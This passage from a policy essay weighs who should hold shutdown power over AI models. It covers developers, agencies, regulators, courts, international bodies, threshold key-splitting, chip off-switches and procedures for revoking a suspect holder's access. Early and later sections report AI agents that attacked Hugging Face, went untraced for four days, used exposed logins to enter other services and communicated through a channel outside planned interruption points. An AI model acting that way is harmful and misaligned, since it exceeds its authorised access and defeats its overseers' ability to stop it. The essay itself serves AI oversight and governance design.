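The developer's competence is also less certain than it seems. OpenAI traced the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to its own agents four days after Hugging Face had stopped it. Representative Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, uses this delay to argue for government power. His office's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) says the models roamed the internet "unchecked for four days" and argues that a human who did the same would have committed a felony. Thierer replies that the system did what it was directed to do, and that the breach doesn't show the need for a mandated kill switch. He may be right about the remedy, but an operator can't be relied on to stop an attack when it doesn't know its own system is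 the attacker.

The developer is the least independent candidate for holding shutdown access. It loses revenue when it stops a popular model and may gain by cutting off a customer that competes with it. Better engineering wouldn't remove either incentive, which is the main reason to give another institution a say.

### An executive agency

Supporters of an executive agency argue that a government can act for everyone and has no sales to lose while it decides. Lieu wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. His co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, presents the bill as stewardship, meaning that people must remain able to control the technology they build. ControlAI adds that a regulator may learn of an emergency that requires stopping several companies' systems at once, which no single developer could do.

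That last argument is strong. A government can also pay for an emergency desk with staff on duty all night. Its competence is more doubtful. The executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 gave security tasks to five senior officials, including the secretary of homeland security and the national cyber director, but named none of them as the lead. None of the five took part when the Commerce Department cut off two Anthropic models later that month.

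That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a government power with conditions attached. Rozenshtein quotes his view that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model found to present unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment". Amodei also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Under his proposal, the government would give the order, but based on someone else's assessment of the risk. The commerce secretary's letter to Anthropic was not backed by a published standard or assessment.

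Amodei has a possible conflict of interest because he runs Anthropic, which would be subject to this power. A rule requiring expensive assessments could hurt smaller competitors more than Anthropic. He was also writing about releasing models, and shutting down a model already in use carries different risks. Blocking a release withholds a benefit that users don't yet have, but stopping a model that a hospital depends on can hurt patients within hours. An assessment for a shutdown would therefore have to cover the danger of stopping the model as well as the danger of leaving it on.

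His protective measures would also have to do more than require consultation. Computer Weekly reports that under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering a slowdown or shutdown. Their departments might contribute useful knowledge, but all three officials serve under the same president, so consultation would do little to protect a company or newspaper the president wanted to punish.

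### The case against trusting one executive

Research on how AI could concentrate power gives a reason for caution that does not depend on the current president's character. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk, compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In one, the US government races to build the most advanced systems and takes control of AI development worldwide. They rate the risk of "bad lock-in" as high in this scenario, meaning that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. They list "authoritarian power grabs" among the failures the government would have to avoid.

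These ratings are their own judgements, and a government that builds the most powerful AI has far more power than one that can only shut down other people's. Some of the reasoning still applies to shutdown access. A government with shutdown access to every major provider could cut off a court, an opposition party or a newspaper while its own agencies kept using the same models. The more those institutions depended on AI, the greater the government's advantage would be. The next government would also inherit this power, whatever the intentions of the one that created it.

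Direct access would make such an abuse easier than legal authority alone would. An official with only legal authority needs the company's employees to carry out a shutdown order, and they can refuse, ask a judge to intervene or tell the press. Anthropic, for example, announced the June order on the evening it arrived. An official who could shut down the model from a government console could do so without anyone outside the government knowing until the service failed.

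A government can usually stop a hosted model with legal authority alone if the company running it obeys the law. In June, the Commerce Department only had to send a letter, and Anthropic shut off both models within hours. The usual objection is that authority is worthless without the means to enforce it. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* calls a legal kill switch without technical infrastructure "a declaration rather than a control". That is true for published models that anyone can copy, and for a company that can't find the fault or won't obey. For hosted models, a government would need its own access mainly when the company couldn't or wouldn't act, and a law could limit the access to those cases.

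### An independent regulator

An independent regulator would be a public body whose leaders serve fixed terms and can't be dismissed for an unwelcome decision. It could have an agency's legal powers without taking instructions from ministers. It would also deal with developers regularly, so it could learn about their systems before an emergency.

A regulator independent of ministers could still depend on developers. Perez points out that regulators are only beginning to build the capacity to evaluate models and therefore rely on the developer's account. Such a regulator might have the legal right to overrule the developer but lack the evidence to do so. He proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see evidence, and creating an emergency public power to order servers, processors and electricity to be shut off. Access to evidence seems more urgent,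 because without it the regulator would be guessing when to use its power.

Perez also warns that a single authority would have to stay in contact with every place where someone can halt a system, sequence the steps and check that each had worked. Splitting the job among several agencies would make coordination even harder. A regulator would therefore need people who knew the hospital's technicians and the developer's engineers by name, as well as lawyers who could draft a shutdown order.

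The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a reason to have more than one such body worldwide. After the aircraft's second crash in March 2019, China grounded it on 11 March and the main European regulator did so on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which had certified the aircraft, followed on 13 March, the last of the world's main regulators to act. If only the American agency had had the authority, the aircraft could have kept flying everywhere until then. National AI regulators could similarly protect their own users by ordering local hospitals to stop using a foreign model, though they couldn't make its developer withdraw it everywhere.

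### A court

Courts do best on independence and accountability. Judges hear both sides, give reasons and can be overruled on appeal. Under US workplace-safety law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant. The labor secretary has to ask a federal court for an order, which gives the owner some protection from a careless or vindictive inspector.

Courts would be slow to act because they have no engineers watching the system and both sides need time to present evidence. Perez concludes that courts and agencies are least able to deal with a catastrophe that develops faster than they can act. A duty judge could hear urgent applications at night, but would have to decide on one side's evidence about a technology that few judges understand, which would weaken some of the reasons to trust a court.

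Courts are better suited to reviewing a stop soon after it begins, which they can do without shutdown access. Under the US Clean Air Act, for example, the environmental regulator can issue its own emergency order, lasting up to 60 days, when going to court first isn't practicable. For the hospital's model, 60 days would be far too long to wait for review, but with a limit of two or three days, an agency could act at once and then have to justify the stop to a judge.

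### An international body

A national institution with shutdown access can't do much about systems run in other countries. Thierer makes this point against the American bill, noting that US law "does not govern Chinese systems" and that American developers could fall behind if only they faced such rules. Others want to extend the power beyond one country. ControlAI suggests an international kill switch that a world leader could call on. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies publicly called for an international capacity to slow automated AI development.

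The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from Barnett and Scher. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let countries monitor and, if they chose, restrict dangerous AI development and deployment. Control over specialised chips would be one of the main tools. Barnett and Scher want countries to build the Off Switch now and expect them to use it for a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI until researchers have justified confidence that it is safe to continue, which could take decades. They argue that even people who doubt the extinction risk should want the ability to stop, because it would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability.

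A body strong enough to enforce a worldwide halt could also abuse its power. Barnett and Scher rate the Off Switch and Halt as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but "mid" for bad lock-in, the same rating they give a light-touch world much like today's. So even its supporters don't rate the Off Switch as better than doing little at preventing entrenched authoritarian power. Their agenda leaves open which features the Off Switch would need and how governments should respond to an emergency. The hardest part may be deciding who can call a Halt, and how the other members could stop a powerful state from using one to hold back a competitor while secretly continuing its own AI development.

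Another problem is that governments that have to negotiate before acting won't stop a cyberattack that is over in an hour. When Conficker, a computer worm, began spreading in late 2008, security companies, internet registries and service providers voluntarily worked together to contain it. But a participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because anyone it tried to force would have quit. A treaty could create the obligations that the group lacked, but negotiating one would take years.

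For the hospital in Warsaw that depends on American models, the advantage of an international body is that it is the only candidate outside Poland in which the Polish government might have a vote. But the Off Switch is meant for the frontier of AI development, where a slow decision may be good enough. An international body is poorly suited to deciding quickly whether to turn off a model in a hospital at six in the evening.

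### No central holder

The remaining option is to give no institution a general power to shut AI systems down. Each business would control its own use of AI, developers would control their own models, and victims would defend their own networks. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said after the July attack that AI safety "will be solved in the open, collaboratively", with broad access to AI for defenders.

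His company's experience is the best evidence for this view, because the victim stopped the intrusion before the developer had traced it and without any government order. It also shows the limits, since Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems but couldn't turn them off. Lieu's office says the agents also used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services. Each victim would have had to find and stop them separately.

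Even if no central institution held shutdown power, developers and cloud companies would still have it, and the hospital would still have little recourse against them.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) note public pressure for action, citing a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity and half said development should be paused. They object that lawmakers want kill switches even though it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified. This doesn't show that nobody should hold the power. But a legislature that can't answer those questions can't apply any of the five tests, because the competence needed to stop one account is quite different from the competence needed to stop a model used by a whole country.

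### Where the positions part

Hardly anyone in this debate objects to developers being able to stop their own models. The first disagreement is about whether giving shutdown access to anyone outside the company would help in an emergency. ControlAI expects emergencies in which a government has to stop several companies quickly. Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could "immediately use" a law like the AI Kill Switch Act to solve a cyber intrusion. Drills could settle much of this disagreement. If an agency took two days in a drill to reach a decision that a developer's engineers reached in twenty minutes, its shutdown power would be useful mainly against developers that refused to act.

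Thierer and Rozenshtein also disagree about what happens if Congress does nothing. Thierer treats a mandated kill switch as a new danger that Congress can avoid by rejecting the bill. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards for a power that officials are already using under export law. Rozenshtein has the better evidence on this point, because rejecting a bill wouldn't repeal export law, although a badly written bill could give officials wider power than they have now.

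They also disagree about whether rules can restrain a government that wants to abuse the power. Amodei's proposal depends on outside assessors and safeguards continuing to work when a president would prefer to ignore them. Someone who expects those safeguards to fail has reason to deny direct access even to officials with legal authority, so that an abusive order must go through people who can refuse it, although those people could also refuse a justified order.

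People who seem to disagree about shutdown access may want to stop different things. Barnett and Scher mainly want to prevent the creation of systems that nobody can control, and would accept a long delay in the benefits of AI to do so. A hospital manager who relies on an AI system for tonight's triage notes could support an international halt on training more powerful models and, without contradiction, oppose letting any distant official turn off the system the hospital already uses.

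## How can shutdown power be divided among several holders?

Several institutions can hold shutdown power together so that none can use it alone, much as some companies require more than one signature on a cheque. In the hospital network's case, the developer could program its servers to obey an outside shutdown order only if three of five chosen institutions had signed it.

This kind of threshold control restricts only the orders it covers. Someone with physical access to the machines can still unplug them, and the developer can still stop its own model. Threshold control is therefore most useful for orders from outside the company and for the few internal accounts that can stop the service for every customer.

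### Splitting a key

Anyone who has the secret signing key can sign a shutdown order. An accident can destroy the key if there is only one copy, but if there are five, a thief needs to find only one of them. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) solves this problem by splitting the key into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, while *k* − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it. Padlocks are impractical for this. In a puzzle Shamir cites, eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present, which would require 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist.

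Shamir's method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 42, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The person setting up the scheme picks a random number, say 7, and draws a line that starts at a height of 42 and rises by 7 with each step. The first holder receives the height after one step, 49. The second receives 56 and the third 63. If the first and third holders share their numbers, they can work out that the line rises by 14 over two steps, so it started at 42. The first holder alone knows only one point, so the line could have started anywhere.

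If three of five holders have to agree, the line becomes a curve, such as *q*(*x*) = 42 + 5*x* + 2*x*², where 5 and 2 are the random numbers. The holders receive 49, 60, 75, 94 and 117. Any three of these points determine the curve, but two do not. The first three holders, for example, can recover the key by calculating 3 × 49 − 3 × 60 + 75 = 42. A scheme that requires *k* holders uses *k* − 1 random numbers. Real keys are much longer, and Shamir does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes every possible key equally likely to someone with too few pieces.

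The holders can also replace their pieces without changing the key, by choosing another curve that starts at the same point. A thief who stole one piece in January and two more in June could not combine them if the holders had changed curves in between.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

In Shamir's example, a company requires three executives to sign each cheque. Each executive carries a card with one piece of the signing key. A machine reads three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys its copy. A dishonest executive would need two accomplices. But the machine briefly contains the whole key, so someone who had tampered with it could copy the key and sign alone from then on.

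A threshold signature avoids this weakness. Each holder uses their own piece of the key to compute part of a signature on a particular order, and the parts combine into a complete signature without anyone assembling the key. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), the US standards agency NIST asks for schemes whose output is interchangeable with that of an ordinary scheme. The developer's servers could then check a threshold signature as they would any other. The call also covers ways for holders to generate a key jointly, so that nobody has the whole key even at the start.

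The mathematics is more developed than the standards. *RFC 9591* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues) specifies FROST, a threshold signature protocol that needs only two rounds of messages between the signers. But NIST is still collecting proposals and scheduled 24 preview talks on them for September and October 2026. NIST (2019) warned that threshold schemes create new difficulties in validating claims about an implementation's security.

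The servers could more simply require three separate, ordinary signatures. This would also record who signed, which a FROST signature alone does not. Investigators may need that record after a shutdown, so the simpler option may be better for the hospital's model. Threshold signatures are more useful for equipment that can check only one key.

### The chance of each error

Suppose an attacker gains control of each of *n* holders with probability *p* in a given year, and that these events are independent. The attacker can shut the system down after gaining control of at least *k* holders. The chance of a wrongful activation is therefore:

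P(wrongful activation) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders out of *n*. In a real emergency, suppose each holder is available and willing to act with probability *q*. The system keeps running if fewer than *k* of them are:

P(failure to stop) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *q*ⁱ (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *k* − 1

The table uses *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.9. These values are only illustrative.

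| Holders who must agree | Wrongful activation, per year | Failure to stop, per emergency |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 2% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| Two of five | 0.38% | 0.046% |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 0.86% |
| Four of five | 0.00008% | 8.1% |
| All five | Almost zero | 41% |

Requiring three of five holders to agree makes a wrongful shutdown about 250 times less likely than with a single holder, and failure to shut the system down in an emergency about 12 times less likely. Requiring all five almost eliminates wrongful shutdowns, but the system would keep running in two out of five emergencies because at least one holder was asleep, unreachable or unconvinced.

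Whether shutdown should require two or three of five holders to agree depends on whether a wrongful shutdown or a failure to shut down in an emergency does more harm. If an emergency occurs in one year out of twenty and the two errors are equally harmful, requiring three holders leads to much less expected harm. If failing to shut down is ten times as harmful as a wrongful shutdown, the two arrangements are about equal.

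These results also depend on how long the holders have to respond. If they have ten minutes in the middle of the night, *q* might fall to 0.5. A rule requiring three of five holders would then fail half the time, as often as a single holder would, while a rule letting any one of the five act would fail only 3% of the time.

### When one cause affects every holder

The formulas apply only if the holders are independent, but they might all use the same signing software or be subject to the same government. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a single cause puts all five under an attacker's control. If three of the five must agree, the chance of wrongful activation then rises about 130-fold, from 0.008% to 1.01%, so dividing the power only roughly halves the 2% risk from a single holder. Adding holders would hardly help, since requiring five of nine would still leave the risk at 1%.

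A single problem that affects all the holders can also prevent a justified shutdown. If there is a 1% chance that a telephone or network failure makes all of them unreachable during an emergency, the chance of failing to stop the system rises from 0.86% to about 1.8%. A false report from the developer could also mislead all the holders if they all rely on it.

Making the holders different would therefore help more than adding more of them. They could use different software, ways of communicating and sources of evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) makes the same case for AI chips. If chip designs vary, an attacker who defeats one design can attack only a fraction of the chips.

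Governments are harder to guard against, because one legal order can apply to several holders at once. A government that can command three of the five holders can order a shutdown, or block one because the remaining two are too few. No government should therefore be able to command more than two of the five. The drawback is that foreign holders may respond more slowly and may have their own reasons to refuse.

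### Two systems that divide control

The internet's domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, relies on a signing key at its top level. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, keeps this key in tamper-resistant devices at one site in California and one in Virginia. Each site has seven "crypto officers", volunteers from the internet community, and at least three must take part to activate the key. Another seven people hold pieces of the key to an encrypted backup, and five of them must cooperate to recover the backup. About every three months, participants hold a filmed ceremony, following a published script, and use the signing key to sign the material needed for the next quarter.

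Even with months to plan, these ceremonies can go wrong. In February 2020, a faulty lock on a safe delayed one by several days. That April, during the pandemic, officers who couldn't travel sent ICANN the keys to their deposit boxes and took part remotely. The participants also signed nine months' worth of material instead of three, in case they couldn't meet again soon. This kept the system working, but ICANN's staff temporarily had physical keys that the rules normally keep from them. Holders of an AI shutdown key could copy the public record and the separate recovery group, but not the need to travel, because an emergency might leave them only minutes.

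The United States uses a two-person rule to protect its nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each of the two people present must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a launch control centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers check that an order is authentic and turn their keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally also needs a crew in a second control centre to do the same.

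The two-person rule for nuclear weapons protects against a rogue officer, but the US president alone can order their use. An AI law could have the same gap if it required two officials to carry out a shutdown but let one minister order it. Shamir's scheme can also concentrate power if some holders receive more pieces than others. In his example, a company president with three pieces can sign a cheque alone, while ordinary executives with one piece each need two colleagues.

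### Slowing alone, stopping together

Each holder could also have a weaker power to use alone when there isn't time to gather three. For example, any one of the five could slow the hospital's model for up to an hour, while a full shutdown would still require three. Suppose a wrongful full shutdown does 100 units of harm and a wrongful hour of slowing does one. The expected harm from wrongful activation would be 9.6 units a year if any one holder could order a full shutdown, but about 0.1 if a holder acting alone could only slow the model.

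These figures are also invented. Slowing a system could do as much damage as shutting it down, for example if it delayed the sorting of security alerts by an hour during a break-in. The rules might let one holder slow scheduling but require two to slow alert sorting. They would also have to prevent a holder from renewing the slowdown every hour, perhaps by requiring the others to approve any repeat.

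Another way to gain time is to delay the system's irreversible actions. Perez suggests that the law could require some money transfers to wait before they settle, and some deleted files to stay recoverable. He would delay only actions that could do enough harm to justify the wait. If the hospital's model had to wait ten minutes before sending out a change to the night shift, the holders would have that time to block a mistake.

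### Restarting and time limits

If the same five holders control both stopping and restarting, an attacker who controls three of them can stop the model and keep it off, because the other two are too few to restart it. A separate group with its own keys should therefore decide whether to restart the model. That group would also need to require several members to agree, since some attackers would want to restart a dangerous system.

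The decisions to stop and restart a system should also be separated because holders may have to stop it on suspicion, before anyone understands the fault, while a restart should depend on tests of the repair or evidence that there was no fault. The people who ordered the stop may be reluctant to admit that it was a mistake, or may be blamed if they restart the system too early.

A time limit ends a shutdown that nobody reconsiders. Perez proposes that emergency orders give reasons and expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that they are necessary. If the commerce secretary's open-ended letter to Anthropic had instead expired after three days, he would have had to justify five renewals before he lifted the last controls.

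A shutdown order could expire before anyone has repaired the model, and the developer could then decide alone to turn it back on. Perez would therefore have each order state the conditions for resuming service and who may certify that the developer has met them. A law would still have to specify what happens if the order expires without that certification. One option is to let the ban end on the expiry date but require the developer to explain publicly why the model is safe to restart.

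### A working stop at every site

Unlike threshold control, which divides the decision to stop a system, Perez's "plural interruptibility" divides the work of carrying out that decision. He would require each company that controls part of an AI agent, from the model to the power supply, to maintain a working way to stop that part and to use it when ordered. A regulator could then order a stop without holding the companies' passwords.

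Before the agent went into service, these companies would also need a plan that bound them all. For the hospital's scheduling agent, the plan might have the hospital disconnect the shift roster first, so that no half-finished changes got through. The cloud company would then stop the agent's program, and the developer would block its access to the model. Perez notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing with their suppliers on technical access and assistance. The Act doesn't require those agreements to cover shutdowns, but they would be a suitable place to do so.

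Perez proposes an emergency power over servers, processors and electricity. The agency that oversees an AI system could order companies to interrupt only a specified activity, and only when necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. The order would have to limit disruption to other users, and those affected could seek prompt review. Plans would also need updating as agents change. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 communicated through a shared store of software components, which was not among the six points of interruption Perez originally listed.

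Plural interruptibility mainly makes the agent less likely to keep running when it should stop. It could make wrongful shutdowns more likely, because an impostor could try to trigger any working stop. Perez therefore wants each company to verify both who sent an order and whether the sender may demand that particular action. The agent should have no control over these checks. Adding threshold control would reduce the risk further, because three of five holders would have to sign an order to stop the whole agent, and each company would check the signatures before stopping its part.

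### Off-switches built into chips

Thresholds could also govern the renewable licences that some researchers want to build into AI chips. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a 2024 proposal by Girish Sastry and colleagues for such licences and a remote kill switch, but warns that such switches could give hackers "a juicy target". Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposed licensing through firmware, the software built into a chip. He thought existing chips might support this within a year, but that attackers with physical access could bypass it.

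In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes a more secure design. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits, and each circuit would generate a random number and send it to the licence issuer, who would return a signed licence valid only for that number. The licence would give the circuit an allowance, which the chip would use up as it worked. When the allowance reached zero, the circuit would block an essential function, such as addition or the movement of data. To bypass the off-switches, an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of a modern AI chip.

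The chips stop by default because nobody can reliably send a stop signal to a hidden chip with no internet connection. The threshold therefore sets how many holders must agree to keep the chips running, instead of how many must agree to stop them. If three of five holders have to sign each renewal, the chips stop whenever three are unavailable or refuse. The 0.86% in the table becomes the chance of an unwanted shutdown at each renewal. If the holders tried to renew once a day and a missed renewal stopped the chips at once, the chance of at least one unwanted shutdown in a year would be 96%.

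Longer licences would prevent most of these shutdowns. Petrie suggests making them last for days, which would leave time to repair a broken connection or deliver new licences by satellite or by hand. But if a licence lasted a week, a dangerous model could run for up to a week after the holders decided to stop it. Chip licences would therefore be a poor way to stop the hospital's model in an emergency. They make more sense for stolen or smuggled chips that nobody can find and unplug.

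The licence keys would also become a new central target. A thief could use them to issue unlimited licences and defeat the off-switch. If someone destroyed every copy, the chips would be permanently disabled, and the hospital's model could return only on other hardware. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses a key, and using different keys for different batches of chips. These measures would make both attacks harder, and separate keys would limit how many chips one theft could affect.

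Petrie would build the public key that checks licences permanently into each chip. This prevents tampering, but it also means that nobody could replace the public key if the signing key were stolen. The holders could still renew their pieces of the signing key, so replacing one suspected holder wouldn't require new chips. Each chip's allowance would also return to zero when the chip lost power, so even an ordinary power cut would make the hospital's model unavailable until its chips had received new licences.

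A design flaw repeated in every chip would be another common cause, and Petrie acknowledges that such a flaw could block legitimate use. Academics interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that hardware companies rarely ask leading security research labs to stress-test their products, which is a reason to worry about such flaws.

Chip-level controls are also not ready yet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated the technological readiness of hardware-enabled mechanisms as low, meaning that they lacked even working prototypes, and that of data-centre controls as high. Petrie expects new chips to take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the old ones. If a model is hosted in a known building, the holders don't have to wait for new chips, because the operator can already require several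 signatures before it obeys an outside order to stop.

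## How should access be revoked when abuse is suspected?

Suppose five institutions jointly hold the shutdown key to a hospital network's AI model. One of them signs an order to stop the model and asks the other four to sign too. It gives no reason, and the others see no emergency. A thief or an employee with a grudge may be using the institution's access, or the institution may have noticed a danger the others have missed. Someone other than that institution has to decide quickly whether it should keep its access.

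AI law has few procedures to copy, so the one below borrows from banking, nuclear weapons work and web security. It relies on a review body, a small organisation that is staffed at all hours and can revoke holders' shutdown access but has none of its own. The time limits are suggestions.

| Step | Who decides | Time limit | Why the suspected holder can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | The review body's duty officer | Minutes | An abuser would call it a false alarm |
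| Preservation of logs | A separate log-keeper, automatically | Continuous | An abuser could delete the evidence |
| Interim suspension | The duty officer; a second official must confirm it within 24 hours | Three days, unless a panel extends it | An abuser would keep its access |
| Replacement | The review body, which must take the next name on a list agreed in advance | One hour | An abuser could pick an accomplice |
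| Investigation | Outside investigators hired by the review body | First findings within a week | The holder would be investigating itself |
| Hearing | A panel of three people who took no part in the suspension | Within three days, and again after the first findings | The holder would be judging its own case |
| Reinstatement or revocation | The same panel, with written reasons | One week after the second hearing | An abuser would reinstate itself |

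### The signal and the logs

The 2011 DigiNotar affair is a good argument against letting a holder judge the signal or keep the only logs. DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. Browsers treat a site as genuine if an authority on their trusted list has issued it a certificate, so anyone who could issue certificates in DigiNotar's name could impersonate almost any site.

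*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), written for the Dutch security firm Fox-IT, reconstructs the DigiNotar breach. An intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, cancelled the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the damage. But it had missed one for Google, and for weeks somebody used that certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. Mozilla's *Protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (2011) traces the discovery to an outsider, a Chrome user known as alibo who ran into the attack.

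DigiNotar had not warned the companies that relied on it. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, complained in *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) that DigiNotar had found some of the false certificates six weeks earlier without telling it, although some were for Mozilla's own website. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, lists the lack of immediate reporting first among the major issues. A shutdown holder that lost its key would have the same reasons to keep quiet. Hospital staff, the developer's engineers and the other four holders should therefore be able to report a suspicion directly to the review body.

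DigiNotar also kept most of its logs on the servers the intruder had taken over. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found evidence of tampering with them, so a clean log couldn't prove that nothing had happened. They identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* quotes an earlier finding that the company had no secure central logging.

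For the hospital's model, each holder's system should send a copy of every sign-in, signature and failed attempt to the log-keeper as it happens. The log-keeper would then have the copies before anyone raised an alarm, and preserving them wouldn't alert the suspect.

Good records also protect honest holders, because a holder that could prove its key was locked away at the time of the suspected abuse would have a strong defence. DigiNotar's staff needed smart cards to activate its signing keys, but the company could produce almost no records of when they had used them. It could say only that one card had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion.

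### How much a suspicion proves

Even a fairly accurate alarm can flag mostly honest holders, because abusers are rare. Suppose that 1% of holders abuse their access, and that an alarm catches 90% of the abusers but wrongly flags 5% of the honest holders. Among 10,000 holders, it would flag 90 of the 100 abusers and 495 of the 9,900 honest holders. Only 90 of the 585 flagged holders, or about 15%, would be abusers.

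Suspicion alone justifies only measures that the review body can reverse. Among those flagged, there are 5.5 honest holders for every abuser, so acting against everyone flagged does more good than harm only if leaving an abuser in place would do more than 5.5 times as much damage as acting against an honest holder. That is likely if the review body suspends holders for three days and a stand-in takes over, but much less likely if it removes them permanently.

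The 15% figure depends heavily on how common abuse is. If 10% of holders were abusers, two-thirds of those flagged would be abusers. A second alarm would help if it used different evidence. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first alarm's, about 77% of the holders flagged by both would be abusers.

These figures are all invented, and a review body might see too few real cases of abuse to measure the true figures. It would probably see many false alarms. If the 5% error rate is annual, the alarm would wrongly flag at least one of five honest holders in about 23% of years.

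### Interim suspension

The US Energy Department's Human Reliability Program, which covers people in sensitive nuclear jobs, already suspends workers on suspicion. Under the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, a supervisor who reasonably believes that a worker is unreliable must immediately remove the worker from these duties and notify a programme official within 24 hours. The worker may not enter areas that hold nuclear material, even with an escort.

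The rules define this removal as an "interim, precautionary action", not a finding that the worker is unfit, and removal alone is not a reason to cut the worker's pay. Workers can contest a removal through formal procedures, according to the department's explanation of the rule on the government publishing site govinfo. Counsel Stack's *Human Reliability Program*, an index to the rules, lists a review hearing and an Office of Hearings and Appeals.

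This approach would suit the hospital's model because one person can act immediately but can't keep the decision private. The lack of an automatic penalty also helps, because a duty officer would be less reluctant to suspend a holder that may be innocent, and a holder that had lost its key would have less reason to hide the loss.

The review body should also suspend as little as possible. If a single employee sent the order, the institution could keep its access and let a colleague use a new key, unless its managers were also under suspicion. Suspending individuals matters most for the developer, because a review body can't take away the developer's ability to stop its own model without taking over the company. But a law could let the review body bar a particular engineer or executive from using that ability. US bank regulators can similarly suspend an officer while the bank stays open.

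### One holder fewer

Suspending a holder changes the chances of both errors. The table continues the earlier example, in which an attacker has a 2% chance per year of gaining control of any one holder, and each holder is able and willing to act in 90% of emergencies.

| Arrangement | Wrongful activation, per year | Failure to stop, per emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five, before the suspension | 0.008% | 0.86% |
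| Three of the remaining four | 0.003% | 5.2% |
| Two of the remaining four | 0.23% | 0.37% |
| Three of five, with an equally reliable stand-in | 0.008% | 0.86% |
| Three of five, with an abuser still in place | 0.23% | 5.2% |

If three holders still have to agree after a suspension, a justified stop fails about six times as often, because two absences among the remaining four are enough to prevent it. Requiring only two holders solves that problem but makes a wrongful stop about 30 times as likely. Leaving a real abuser in place carries both of these higher risks, because the abuser needs only two accomplices to stop the model and can refuse to sign when a stop is justified.

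If there is one emergency every twenty years and both errors do equal harm, requiring two of the remaining four holders to agree results in about the same expected harm as requiring three. This assumes the other holders are as safe as before, but whoever stole one key may have used a method that works on the others too. If the chance of an attacker controlling each of them rises from 2% to 10%, the risk of wrongful activation becomes 5.2% when two must agree, compared with 0.37% when three must. Lowering the requirement is therefore most dangerous when the suspected abuse is part of a wider attack.

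Appointing a stand-in promptly avoids having to choose. Even one who responds in only 70% of emergencies would reduce the rate of failure to stop the system from 5.2% to 1.8%. Stand-ins should take part in drills and hold keys that don't work until the review body activates them. The person who raised the alarm shouldn't choose the stand-in, because they could then make a false accusation to get an ally appointed. Using a fixed list prevents this if independent people drew it up.

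No one can stand in for some institutions because they own the machines. DigiNotar is a precedent for such cases. On 3 September 2011, its board appointed an operational director who acted on behalf of the Dutch state, and the company kept running the equipment under that director.

### Making old keys useless

A suspension achieves little if the holder can still get in another way, as allegedly happened in the Austin car case. The review body needs to know in advance about every account, password, entry badge and signing key the holder can use. It also has to close any open sessions, since changing a password doesn't always end them.

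If each holder has its own ordinary signing key, the developer's servers keep a list of the five matching public keys. Deleting a holder's key from the list invalidates that holder's future signatures, and adding the stand-in's key lets the stand-in sign instead. But anyone who can edit the list can remove holders or invent new ones, so the servers should accept a change only if several officials of the review body have signed it.

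If the holders have pieces of one shared key, nobody can be sure of taking a piece back, because its holder may have copied it, so the other holders have to make the old piece useless. In the earlier Shamir example, the key was 42 and the fifth holder received 117. If the review body suspends that holder, the others can switch to a new curve that also starts at 42, such as 42 + 6*x* + 3*x*². Their new numbers are 51, 66, 87 and 114, and a stand-in at the sixth point receives 186.

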